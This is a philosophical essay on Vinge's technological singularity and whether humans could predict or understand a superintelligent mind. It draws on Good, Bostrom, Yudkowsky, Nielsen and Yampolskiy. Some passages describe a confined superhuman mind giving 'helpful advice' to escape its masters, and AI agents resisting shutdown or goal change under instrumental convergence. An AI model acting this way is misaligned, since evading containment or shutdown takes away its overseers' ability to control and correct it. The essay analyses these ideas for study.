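# The technological singularity as a limit of human understanding, and whether what lies beyond it would be human

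## What Vinge meant by the singularity

Vernor Vinge used "the technological singularity" to mean the point at which greater-than-human intelligence arrives and people's older models of the future stop working. Vinge (1944–2024) taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, and the idea owes something to both jobs. He held that once such minds exist, humans can no longer foresee or properly understand what comes next, and he called the time after their arrival the posthuman era. He was therefore making two claims, one about what people could know about a much greater mind and one about whether the beings who come after us would still be human in any sense that matters.

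### From von Neumann to Vinge

The term "singularity" is older than Vinge's use of it. After the mathematician John von Neumann died in 1957, his friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote a long obituary, *John von Neumann* (1958), for the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*. In it, Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. His paraphrase of the conversation is one sentence long, follows a passage about the aesthetics of mathematics and von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose interest in science, and doesn't mention machines smarter than humans.

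The phrase has a technical meaning in mathematics. Near an essential singularity, a function comes arbitrarily close to every complex number, so it approaches no limit there, not even infinity (e^(1/z) behaves this way at z = 0). A page later, Ulam remarks that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his forecasts by "a sort of analytic continuation", the technique of extending a function beyond the region where it is already known. That technique cannot extend a function to an essential singularity. Ulam did not connect the two remarks, and von Neumann may have chosen the phrase casually, but the image fits the idea that extrapolation from the past works up to some point and fails there.

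*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes an argument that the British mathematician I. J. Good made in 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities" of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intellect far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but no one did. Vinge agreed with him about the runaway improvement but thought he had not followed it to its worst consequence. Such a machine, Vinge wrote, would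 be no more humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

Vinge had come to the subject through fiction. He recalls in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* that in 1962, as a high-school senior, he was planning a story about the first man with a direct link between mind and computer. His younger sister liked only the part about the chimpanzee on which the scientists would try the device first. So he wrote the chimpanzee's story and put off "the important story, the one with a human hero" until he was famous. John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, bought the chimpanzee story, and it appeared in 1966 as "Bookworm, Run!". Vinge could write the chimpanzee, Norman Simmons, because he ends up only about as clever as a person, whereas the human hero would have become cleverer than any human author.

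Vinge first called the general problem a technological singularity on a scientific panel in 1982. He later told the magazine *Locus* that if people ever made a human-equivalent intelligence, the creative impetus would soon come from somewhere other than us, so what followed would be "in some sense unknowable". In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge calls his 900-word column in *Omni*, published in January 1983, his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction excerpts both the column and the *Locus* interview in its entry *Singularity*. The column took its image from physics rather than mathematics, predicting that human history would reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Vinge also advised writers that a story set more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between, to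 hold progress back far enough for the world to stay intelligible.

Vinge read von Neumann as expecting ordinary progress to become so advanced that nobody could know what lay beyond it. Vinge himself thought the future would become unknowable because something smarter than a human would arrive. Without that, he wrote in 1993, there would only be a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. The difference matters for what follows because a world that changes too fast for people to keep up with and a world run by minds they cannot follow are hard to know for different reasons.

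### The 1993 paper

Vinge gave the idea its standard form at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute held in March 1993. Within thirty years, the abstract announces, people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and the human era will end shortly after. He named four ways it could happen:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
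- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as a single superhuman entity;
- links between people and computers so intimate that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the human intellect itself.

Only the first of these is artificial intelligence in the usual sense. The others involve people, and Vinge suspected that the human-computer route, which he called intelligence amplification, would be much easier than building a mind from nothing, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. The first greater-than-human mind might therefore be an enhanced human mind. In a later talk he spoke of creatures that we might "create (or become)". The possibility of becoming them is central to the question of whether what lies beyond the singularity would be human.

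Vinge gave dates in answer to a jibe from the writer Charles Platt, who had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such promises for thirty years. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. His estimate relied on the steady growth of computing hardware, and he openly acknowledged how uncertain it was. He reports that most participants at a workshop in August 1992 thought computers were ten to forty years away from matching the raw power of a brain. One minority thought the largest machines of the day were already within a factor of a thousand. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, which could leave the machines short by a factor of ten billion. If this second minority was right, there might never be a singularity, only very powerful hardware that nobody could improve any further.

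Vinge used trial and error to explain why he expected a break with the past and not just a speed-up. Animals can adapt and even invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests solutions in the world itself. Humans can run "what if's" in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that minds running such simulations at far higher speeds would open a gap as wide as the one between us and the lower animals. He said he had only analogies for what would happen a month or two, or a day or two, after the event, and the one he gave was the rise of humankind.

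Vinge thought science-fiction writers had felt this first. "Hard" science fiction, which tries to respect known science, depends on extrapolating from present technology to particular future events. Its writers increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set their unknowable futures millions of years away, but now careful extrapolation reached the unknowable in the near future. Even an interplanetary empire, let alone a galactic one, seemed to be the work of minds that no human author could portray. This is weak evidence, since the writers' difficulty may only show that novels need characters readers can follow. But it does show what sort of ignorance Vinge had in mind, because the writers could still describe spaceships but could no longer portray the people flying them.

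Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind that is human-level but faster. He was responding to the engineer Eric Drexler, who had proposed confining superhuman machines and examining their results from outside. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house with only a narrow data link to their masters. If the masters think a million times more slowly than you do, a year of your time is about half a minute of theirs, and over some years you would surely think of "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. Vinge guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. At that ratio, three weeks would give it more than fifty thousand years of thinking.

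Strong superhumanity is a difference in kind. Vinge admitted that he could not say precisely what it would be like, but he illustrated the idea by imagining a dog's mind sped up until it had lived through a thousand years. He asked whether it would have reached a single human insight. He plainly expected the answer to be no, though he allowed that a dog's mind that had first been cleverly rewired might be different. He complained that most speculation about superintelligence pictures only the weak version, and thought the best guesses about the world after the singularity would come from thinking about the strong one. He guessed that strongly superhuman beings would share thoughts far faster than speech or writing allows, and that pieces of a self could merge, multiply, or grow and shrink to suit the problem.

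A weakly superhuman mind is by definition a human sort of mind running faster, so a person with enough time could follow any one of its thoughts, but outsiders could not keep up with it. Only a strongly superhuman mind might have thoughts that we could not understand however much time we had. This leaves a gap in Vinge's 1993 argument, because the passage about faster simulation is about speed, and he said that speed does not make a dog into a person. His case that the future would be incomprehensible rests more on the dog example and the comparison with the rise of humankind than on any trend in hardware.

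### One word, several claims

In September 1998 the members of the Extropians mailing list, where enthusiasts for going beyond human limits met to argue, spent two weeks on Vinge's idea. The economist Robin Hanson wanted to know what exactly Vinge was claiming. Vinge's answer, among the posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), came down to two points:

1. Superhuman intelligence looks like a plausible eventuality if technical progress continues for a while longer.
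2. Its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

Vinge left everything else about the posthuman world open. He said he liked to speculate about it, usually after acknowledging that he had no business doing so. Hanson was unimpressed and concluded that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" just that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". He thought Vinge's dramatic opinions about dates and speed were separate from the concept, and that Vinge had not defended them.

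Hanson was right about the dates and the speed. But the second point is more than a claim that changes will be big. Vinge illustrated it in interviews: if you brought Mark Twain to the twenty-first century by time machine, you could explain it to him in a day or two, but you could never explain it to a goldfish. Past inventions had consequences that nobody foresaw, but people could understand them once they arrived. Vinge thought the consequences of superhuman intelligence would remain incomprehensible even to people who observed them directly.

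Vinge never settled how opaque the future beyond the singularity would be, and he gave both a mild and an absolute version of the claim. When an audience pressed him on what he meant, he said "less understandable", which is a matter of degree and leaves room for understanding much of it. In an interview, Wired's *Singular Visionary* (2010), he called his claim "very narrow" but then made it very broad by saying that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, wrote that events beyond the singularity are as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm", which rules out even partial understanding.

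The philosopher Nick Bostrom, commenting on Vinge the same year, distinguished three ideas in Vinge's use of "singularity". *Verticality* is the claim that change will become extremely fast. *Superintelligence* is the claim that minds will arise that far exceed the best human minds across nearly all intellectual work. *Unpredictability* is the claim that we cannot know what the world will be like afterwards. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but it was unclear which were part of the definition. If change became very fast and superintelligence arrived, but people could predict the results quite well, one could say either that there had been no singularity or that there had been one and Vinge was mistaken about its nature. Bostrom thought this was a purely verbal question but worth settling, since people who answer it differently will misunderstand each other.

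Nine years later, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the advocates into schools and described each as having a moderate core claim and a strong one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Progress follows smooth curves, so we can date future inventions fairly precisely | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
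| Event horizon | Minds better than ours will make a future different in kind from anything before | To know what a superhuman mind would do you must be as smart as it is, so the future after it is absolutely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make still smarter minds, which closes a feedback loop | The loop runs away to superintelligence before it meets physical limits | I. J. Good, Yudkowsky himself |

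Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another, but the strong ones tend to conflict. Someone who extrapolates today's curve of computing power to 2099 assumes that no greater mind will change the curve in a way we cannot predict, and that no runaway growth in intelligence will far exceed it. Much confusion about the singularity comes from people who hold all of the strong claims at once. Vinge's 1993 paper adds to this confusion because it presents a hardware trend, Good's runaway and the opaque wall within a few pages.

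Yudkowsky was right that the event horizon is the original meaning, but it is doubtful that Vinge held the strong form of it, in which the future after superintelligence is absolutely unpredictable. Vinge recommended one way of making "best guesses" about that future over another, and he would have had no grounds for doing so if he had held the strong form. In 1998 he also ranked the ways the singularity might come about, with "no Singularity" in second place because people might never learn to manage the complexity of software.

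Unpredictability in Bostrom's list and the event horizon in Yudkowsky's are the only items that concern what people could know about a greater mind, and they are the subject here. Both take superintelligence as a premise, but neither requires it to arrive by 2030, to arrive quickly, or to come from an intelligence explosion.

### Predicting, understanding and evaluating

Even "unpredictability" can mean three things: that we can't predict what a mind will do or bring about, that we can't understand its thoughts and reasons, or that we can't evaluate whether its existence and acts are good.

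A person can predict an event without understanding it, and can sometimes evaluate it without much understanding if there is a record of similar events to go on. For example, a four-year-old whose father takes her to a clinic for a vaccination remembers her last visit, so she knows in the waiting room that she will get a needle. She does not understand why, because she knows nothing about germs or immunity, and so she wrongly judges the injection to be an outrage. Her father may know hardly more immunology than she does, but he judges the visit correctly because he knows how vaccinated and unvaccinated children tend to fare.

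Hal Finney made the same point in the 1998 debate, in reply to people on the list who often said that a posthuman will be to a human as a human is to an insect, and concluded that we can know nothing about posthumans. A butterfly avoids large animals, including humans, and since some humans do try to catch butterflies, its inborn caution amounts to a correct prediction of human behaviour. Lice and cockroaches thrive around humans, though none of these insects understands anything about us. Finney argued that the analogy, if it holds, supports Vinge's claim that we could not understand posthumans but counts against his claim that we could not predict them, at least for the few aspects of their behaviour that fall within our own models.

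### Two meanings of "human"

Vinge's other claim, that what follows would be posthuman, depends on what "human" means, and the word has at least two uses. It can name the biological species *Homo sapiens*, to which one belongs by descent. It can also name a moral standing, as when a prisoner demands that his guards treat him as a human being.

The texts do not consistently separate the question of what humans can know from the question of what is human. In the NASA version of his paper, Vinge says that the change will be, "from the human point of view", a throwing away of all the previous rules, which is a remark about how it will look to observers. In *Technological Singularity*, a slightly altered version for *Whole Earth Review*, Vinge (1993) calls it a throwing-away of "all the human rules", which sounds more like a remark about the end of human ways of living. The edit may mean nothing,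 but a world that humans cannot understand is a different prospect from a world without humans, and either could come about without the other.

In the best case Vinge's paper describes, humans become their own successors, where a successor is anything that descends from humans or is made by them and comes to surpass them. The descent is unbroken, but Vinge doubted that a mind that had to keep growing to live forever would feel much kinship with what it once was. He also thought the new era would be too different to fit the classical frame of good and evil. In the worst case, minds of roughly human ability serve as components of greater minds, and some of them do only signal processing. Vinge wrote that these components, which need not be flesh and blood, might be the closest things left to what we now call human.

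Vinge's first hero, Norman Simmons, is a chimpanzee, and no surgery will make him a member of *Homo sapiens*. When he learns that his keepers are after him, he bundles a few favourite books and his portable typewriter into a bedsheet and heads for the border, convinced that they will kill him if they catch him. A reader who thinks that killing him would be murder is treating him as human in a sense that doesn't depend on species.

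## Can a lesser mind predict a greater one?

Vinge never wrote the important story, the one with the human hero. He tried something similar once, and Campbell rejected it with a letter that began "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge's account of the letter opens *Vingean uncertainty*, an article from Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment. Campbell had seen that an author whose hero is cleverer than any human has to put the hero's plans on the page, and can't do that without thinking of them himself.

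The usual argument that greater minds are unpredictable is a general form of Campbell's difficulty. People mostly state it with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Suppose you could always tell which move Deep Blue would make. Then you could sit down at a board, play whatever you expected Deep Blue to play, and do as well as it does. You can't do as well, so you can't always tell. In general terms:

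1. Whoever could always predict a greater mind's choices could make those choices.
2. Whoever made the same choices would perform as well as the greater mind.
3. A lesser mind does not perform as well as a greater one.
4. So a lesser mind cannot always predict a greater one.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but it is much weaker than the event-horizon claim that the future after superintelligence is absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky described that claim as resting on the same thought about Deep Blue. A lesser mind that cannot always predict a greater mind's choices might still predict them nearly always, and the conclusion applies only to the choices themselves.

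### Testing the premises

The first premise is less secure than the chess example suggests, because in chess anyone who can name a move can make it. You may know that a surgeon is about to tie off an artery and still be unable to do it yourself. If a superintelligence ran a thousand factories, someone who foresaw every order it gave would still lack the factories to carry them out. The argument therefore works only if the greater mind's advantage lies in deciding what to do, and both parties are equally able to do it. This restriction weakens the argument only a little, since deciding well is most of what people mean by intelligence.

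More importantly, the argument that a lesser mind cannot predict a greater one concerns only what a mind can do within a time limit. Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second, or some 36 billion in three minutes. A person with a pencil and a full listing of the program could do the same work at one position a minute and arrive at Deep Blue's move after about 68,000 years. Without a time limit, that person could also play as well as Deep Blue. The argument applies equally to a mind that is merely faster than ours and to one that is better in kind, so it does not show that a greater mind has thoughts beyond our understanding.

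Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an article named after the argument's conclusion, allows for predicting a program by running a copy of it. It says that whoever writes a superhuman chess program gives up the ability to predict its exact moves "without machine aid". Someone with a second Deep Blue, set up identically, could read off the moves before the first one made them. No contradiction follows, because that person could also play as well as Deep Blue by copying the moves. They would no longer be the lesser player, so the third premise fails.

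Predicting a greater mind by running a copy of it would be harder outside chess. Deep Blue's moves depend on little more than the position on the board and the time on the clock, but a mind acting in the world responds to everything it observes, so a copy would need the same observations in advance. If the original found out that someone was consulting a copy, the copy would need that information too. The copy would also be a superintelligence, so anyone worried about the original would have the same reason to worry about the copy. Even with a correct prediction, the person would know what the greater mind was going to do but not why.

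The second premise is sound where results depend only on choices, but the lesser mind must predict all the choices that matter. A club player who guessed nine of every ten of Deep Blue's moves could still lose every game because of the tenth. Some of its moves are easy to guess, as when it has only one legal move. So the argument still allows that a lesser mind could predict most of what a greater one does, provided that it misses enough of the decisive choices to account for the difference in results.

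### What a rating can forecast

A weaker player can also forecast the result of a whole game, often with great confidence. The standard tool is the Elo rating, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. Chess organisations calculate each player's rating from results against other rated players, as ChessBase's *Ranking chess players according to the quality of their moves* explains, and use the ratings to predict further results. If D is the number of points by which one player's rating exceeds the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

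E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0.

| Rating lead, D | Expected score, E |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

With a lead of 800 rating points, the power of ten is 10^(−2), or 0.01, and E is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Over a hundred games, the stronger player should score about 99 points and the weaker about one, perhaps from two draws. The weaker player can calculate this before the match, even though he can't predict the moves that will beat him, and so can someone who doesn't know the rules of chess.

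An Elo forecast depends on the results of past games, however, and a mind that doesn't exist yet has played none. The formula shows that someone can be sure of an outcome without knowing the moves, but it gives no reason to be sure about a player with no record.

Even a single chess move can be partly predictable. A forecaster who knows only the rules can give each of the twenty possible opening moves a probability of 5 percent and will be right exactly as often as he expects to be. Better tools allow much more informative forecasts. *Stopped Watches and Data Analytics* (2017) describes a model that gives every possible move at every turn a probability, based on the values that strong chess programs assign to the moves and on a profile of the player's skill. Because the model relies on these programs to evaluate the moves, it is mostly a case of stronger players forecasting weaker ones. Such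 forecasts are still imperfect. An expanded version of the model gave near-zero probability to some moves that people went on to play.

### Sure of the destination, unsure of the turns

Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) explains how someone can be confident about the result of a process without being able to predict its steps. He imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky's own chess is too weak to tell the two apart, so if asked to guess the next move, he would name the best one he could find, whichever of them was playing. His belief that Kasparov is better is a prediction that the game will end in one of the vast number of positions that count as wins for Kasparov, and that prediction could turn out to be wrong.

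His other example is a lift to the airport. A friend drives him through a city he doesn't know, and at each junction he has no idea which way they will go, but he is confident they will reach the airport. He would be just as confident if the friend lived across town and every turn were different. His prediction is unusual because it doesn't depend on the starting point or the steps in between. An astronomer, by contrast, forecasts where the planets will be next year by starting from where they are now and working forward through every position in between.

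*Vingean uncertainty* (also Arbital's name for this condition) uses an imaginary player called RandomBlue to sharpen the contrast. At each turn you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue draws its move at random from your list, with those probabilities. You therefore have the same expectations about both players' next moves. But you expect Deep Blue to beat you, and you expect to beat RandomBlue, because it will sooner or later draw one of the bad moves to which you gave a small chance. Your predictions of the moves and of the result can disagree in this way because nobody can follow all the ways a game might go. With unlimited computing power, you could work out the result from the probabilities of the moves, and the two would agree.

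A surprising move from Deep Blue should therefore make you more pessimistic about your game, whereas one from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. Deep Blue chooses the move that its search rates highest, so when it plays something you thought very unlikely, the best explanation is usually that the move is stronger than you realised. Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises*, written the day before the essay about Kasparov, describes a "weird balance" between unpredictable actions and predictable outcomes. The link between surprise and strength distinguishes this balance from random play.

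A reader of LessWrong, the forum where these essays appeared, wasn't convinced it was weird. In the discussion of a rerun of *Belief in Intelligence*, he pointed out that nobody can predict a single toss of a fair coin, but anyone can predict that about half of a large number of tosses will be heads, even though a coin isn't intelligent. He suggested dropping the point about unpredictable steps as superfluous.

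He was right that unpredictable steps with a predictable total don't by themselves indicate a mind, but the two forecasts are reliable for different reasons. Coin tosses average out because they are independent, and no toss makes up for another. If someone glues ten of a hundred coins tails-up, the expected number of heads drops from 50 to 45. But if a road to the airport is closed, the friend will drive around it and still get there. The passenger can rely on the result because the driver will correct for obstacles. Yudkowsky calls any process of this kind an "optimization process" and includes natural selection, which has no mind.

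### The cost of getting the goal wrong

According to Yudkowsky, the passenger needs to know three things for his forecast to work: that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route, and knows the city well enough to drive it. If the friend secretly wants him to miss the plane, the turns will be just as hard to guess and the driving just as skilful, but the confident forecast will be wrong. The driver's skill makes the forecast more reliable only if the passenger is right about the goal. If he is wrong, a more skilful driver is more certain to bring about a different outcome.

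The rules of chess determine both what counts as winning and what a player can do. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a strong chess program can use strategies a novice would never imagine, but that the novice still knows it will not reach out and knock over the board. A superintelligence acting in the world would not be limited to a fixed list of moves.

In a simple enough domain, greater intelligence makes no difference. Any careful adult can play noughts and crosses without losing, so even a superintelligence couldn't beat one who concentrates. Chess has the same structure on a larger scale. Plus' *Practice makes perfect* explains that it is a finite game with no random element in which both players can see everything, so a perfect game exists in principle, and two players who knew how to play one could foresee the whole game from the first move. No human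 comes close to playing that well. How unpredictable a greater mind is therefore depends both on the gap between the two minds and on how much room the domain leaves for better ideas.

### Bostrom's case for predicting from values

The best early discussion of whether anyone could know what a superintelligence would want took place in 1998. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson reports that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge and that 13 did, before the argument moved to the Extropians list. Eight of them later published their comments as a chapter, Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013). Vinge noticed that these critics mostly attacked his claim that superhumans would be unknowable, whereas other audiences had usually doubted that anyone could build a human-level machine. Hanson thought human minds were general enough to understand much about very different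 minds, though whether they could predict them is a separate question.

Bostrom replied that people might know what a superintelligence wanted because they would make it, or become it, and could influence its values. With advanced technology, it could make the world fit those values very closely. A forecaster might therefore only need to work out which values the most influential people were likely to hold when the first superintelligence appeared. Each plausible value would give one hypothesis about the future, in which matter within reach ends up arranged to contain as much as possible of the thing valued. Bostrom called this the track hypothesis because events, once set on one of these courses, would follow it to the end.

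He admitted that even someone who knew the right track might not know much about the destination. For example, it might be very hard to work out which physical structures contain the most pleasure, and no one could imagine what the resulting experiences felt like. He also allowed that a superintelligence might acquire unintended values, and saw nothing incoherent about one that wants to turn the universe into the greatest possible number of park benches. But he thought this "presupposes that a serious mistake is made" and did not discuss it further.

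The weak point of his reply is that the forecast is good only if the makers can put the values they choose into the machine. A small error in the goal can lead to a completely different outcome, for the same reason that the passenger can end up nowhere near the airport. Still, the reply shows how much follows from a premise about values, and where a forecaster ought to look. Studying the people who build a superintelligence, and how they give it goals, would improve this kind of forecast more than guessing the machine's plans.

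Bostrom also argued that people who believed in strict unpredictability would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because they could not anticipate what difference their actions would make. This applies even if no one can tell what the values will be. Anyone who tries to influence the outcome must think that some outcomes are more likely after some actions than after others.

Strict unpredictability could still be true, however discouraging it is. But this objection shows that people are inconsistent if they hold the strict view and also campaign for one kind of singularity over another, as Vinge did. In his replies to the thirteen commentators, he hoped for a slow transition because it would be "ever so much safer", and said that in such a case speculating about what superhumans might be like would be "a matter of life and death". Both remarks assume that thinking ahead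 could help. He told Hanson that the mild form of his claim was still very credible, though his intuition continued to favour the strong form.

### Forecasts that need little knowledge of the goal

Bostrom also made a forecast without mentioning values. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space in an expanding sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He didn't say what it would do with the space, but the forecast hardly depends on that, since more matter and energy would help with almost any goal it might have.

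Writers on AI later called this kind of reasoning *instrumental convergence*: agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same means. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom named it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). These means usually include staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more capable and acquiring resources. An agent that has been switched off can't make paperclips or prove theorems, so the paperclip maker and the theorem prover both have a reason to avoid being switched off. *Vingean uncertainty* makes the same inference in reverse. Someone who found a huge alien machine full of superconducting cables could guess that its makers wanted to transmit electrical power efficiently, even with no idea what the power was for.

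The main objection is that an agent may not pursue something even if it would be useful. The quantum physicist Michael Nielsen, another of the thirteen, gave an example before the theory had a name: "Feynman never ran for President". Political power would have helped Richard Feynman with many projects, including physics, but getting it would have taken time that he preferred to spend on physics directly. Whether an agent pursues a useful means depends on what the agent must give up for it, what else is available, and how much of the goal remains to be achieved, so an agent that wants only to finish one proof has little use for vast resources.

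So the forecast is strongest for an agent that plans far ahead and whose goal has no natural stopping point. A forecaster has to know at least whether the agent fits that description before using the forecast. Even then, the forecast only narrows down what the agent will do, not how it will do it. Bostrom cautioned that a superintelligence might pursue these means in ways that would not readily occur to us.

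Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean unpredictable, and argued that to predict is to give some possible futures a higher probability than others. Before the American presidential election of 1996, for example, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence justified a high probability that he would. By this standard, Nielsen thought it ridiculous to claim that nobody could make useful predictions about a world dominated by AI. He used physics to argue that people could at least rule some things out. If Einstein's special theory of relativity is right, a signal sent faster than light could also be used to communicate backwards in time, so even a superintelligence very likely could not send one. Computer scientists have also shown that some problems cannot be solved efficiently on any ordinary computer, no matter who programs it.

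Nielsen's best example of how people discover such limits dates from 1982, when two groups of researchers noticed that quantum mechanics forbids any device that copies an unknown quantum state. The proof used only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s. So even without new physics or any knowledge of a superintelligence's design, people may be able to learn much more about what it can't do.

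Vinge conceded to Nielsen that some clearly stated goals are unattainable, though our physics may be wrong about which ones. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, quotes arguments on both sides from Arbital. People in the tenth century could not have foreseen what people in the twentieth could do, and there is no obvious reason to think that we are the first generation to know the real laws of the universe. On the other hand, people know the rules of some domains very well. Chemists, for example, can be confident that no cleverness will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. The fact that no one from elsewhere seems to have arrived is also weak evidence against faster-than-light travel, which would make their absence harder to explain. These exclusions are useful but rather limited. Nielsen admitted as much when he turned to how political and economic institutions would develop,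 which is what most people would like to know. He wasn't sure that anyone could say much about this, and pointed out that people forecast such things badly even for their own society.

### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, presents unpredictability as an impossibility result, like those in mathematics. He defines it as our inability to "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions an intelligent system will take, even if we know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

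This repeats the Deep Blue argument and has the same gaps. It assumes that the prediction comes in time and that the person has no machine to help. It refutes only the claim that a person could predict *every* decision, so it shows only that the person must get at least one wrong. Yampolskiy accepts this, since he says that unpredictability does not rule out statistical forecasts that are better than random.

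Yampolskiy supports the proof with established theorems and claims about computing. Rice's theorem states that no single method can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial kind of behaviour. The physicist Stephen Wolfram holds that some processes are "computationally irreducible", meaning that the only way to find out what they do is to run them. But neither point depends on one mind being greater than another. Rice's theorem would limit even a superintelligence trying to predict programs written by schoolchildren, and it does not prevent anyone from working out what a particular program will do. Yampolskiy also cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some computationally irreducible physical processes become predictable when described without the small-scale detail, much as one can know who will win a game without knowing the moves.

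He adds a rule of thumb that the predictor's surprise should be roughly proportional to the difference in intelligence between the two minds. This is doubtful, because Yudkowsky would make the same guesses about Kasparov as about Mr. G, and there's no reason to expect his surprise to grow in proportion to the difference between them. In noughts and crosses, even an enormous difference in intelligence would produce hardly any surprise.

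Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible. This may be true, but his proof doesn't show it. A programmer can prove that a chess program will never make an illegal move, and the proof covers even brilliant moves that he could not have predicted. Guaranteeing that a system will never do a certain thing is sometimes much easier than predicting what it will do. Proving that a superintelligence will never do anything harmful would be far harder than the chess proof, partly because no one has a list of harms as exact as the rules of chess. That difficulty would remain even if the superintelligence's actions were easy to predict.

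### Is the limit special to superintelligence?

The philosopher Karl Popper made a similar argument long before Deep Blue, though his did not involve a greater mind. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he set out to refute the idea that social science could discover the future course of history. Popper reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, but no one can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". So no one can predict the course of history, at least so far as it depends on new knowledge. He argued that this holds for any scientific predictor, human or machine, that tries to forecast its own future results. It would get the answer only after the event, too late to count as a prediction. He did not think the argument ruled out every social forecast, and he accepted that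 economists could predict what would happen under given conditions.

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the point in *After Virtue* (1981) with a conversation in the Stone Age. One man predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. His companion asks what a wheel is, and he describes the rim, the spokes and the hub. By describing the wheel he has invented it, so no one can invent it in the next ten years.

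Neither the Stone Age prophet nor Vinge, writing his superhuman hero, can describe an idea in advance without having it. But the prophet may be as intelligent as the inventor. Popper's limit applies even between equals, and it would apply to a superintelligence trying to predict its own discoveries over the next year. The airport passenger's ignorance is more ordinary, since his friend isn't cleverer than he is and merely knows the roads. The inability to foresee everything a greater mind will do is therefore one case of a limit that people have always lived with while still planning for the future.

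A greater mind would still make the limit on prediction much more severe. People sometimes anticipate a new idea from someone of similar ability, which is why two inventors can invent the same device in the same year. They would do so less often with a mind far better at finding ideas, and fewer of the ideas that shape the future would be ones that any human was about to have. If the mind's goal were also unknown, forecasters couldn't use it to predict the outcome either.

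But the person who had never thought of a wheel understood it as soon as someone described it. Chess players who could not have found Deep Blue's best moves can often see afterwards why they worked. The argument from unpredictability doesn't imply that we would be less able to understand a superintelligence's ideas once it had had them. Vinge thought that we would be, and that a superhuman world would be as incomprehensible to us as ours is to Mark Twain's goldfish. To defend that, he would need to show that humans could not understand some thoughts even after someone had explained them.

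## Could there be thoughts no human can understand?

Whether anyone could explain a superintelligence's ideas to us depends on what counts as understanding them. In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne listed 2^67 − 1 as a prime number. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that it is 193,707,721 times 761,838,257,287. The story goes that he gave his lecture without speaking. He worked out 2^67 − 1 on one side of the blackboard, multiplied the two factors on the other, got the same number and sat down. There are at least four things a person might do with Cole's result:

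- *use* it, by crossing 2^67 − 1 off a list of primes because a mathematician said so;
- *check* it, by doing the multiplication;
- *follow* the reasoning that led Cole to those factors, which he said took him three years of Sundays;
- *grasp* the concepts behind it, such as what a prime number is.

People can do some of these without the others. A ten-year-old who is good at long multiplication could check the result without having heard of primes, and many adults know what a prime is but could not follow Cole's search.

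A superintelligence could presumably give us results we could use, such as a drug that works, and we could check many of them by trying them. So Vinge's claim that its world would be incomprehensible must be about whether we could follow its reasoning or grasp its concepts.

### Too long to follow

Some thoughts are out of reach only because they are long. A proof might have a billion steps, each as simple as "all men are mortal, Socrates is a man, so Socrates is mortal". If you read one step a second for eight hours a day, you would need about 95 years, so you would almost certainly die before the end. A thousand people reading at the same pace could share out the steps and finish in about five weeks. If none of them found a mistake, they would have excellent grounds for believing the theorem, even though none of them had followed the whole proof.

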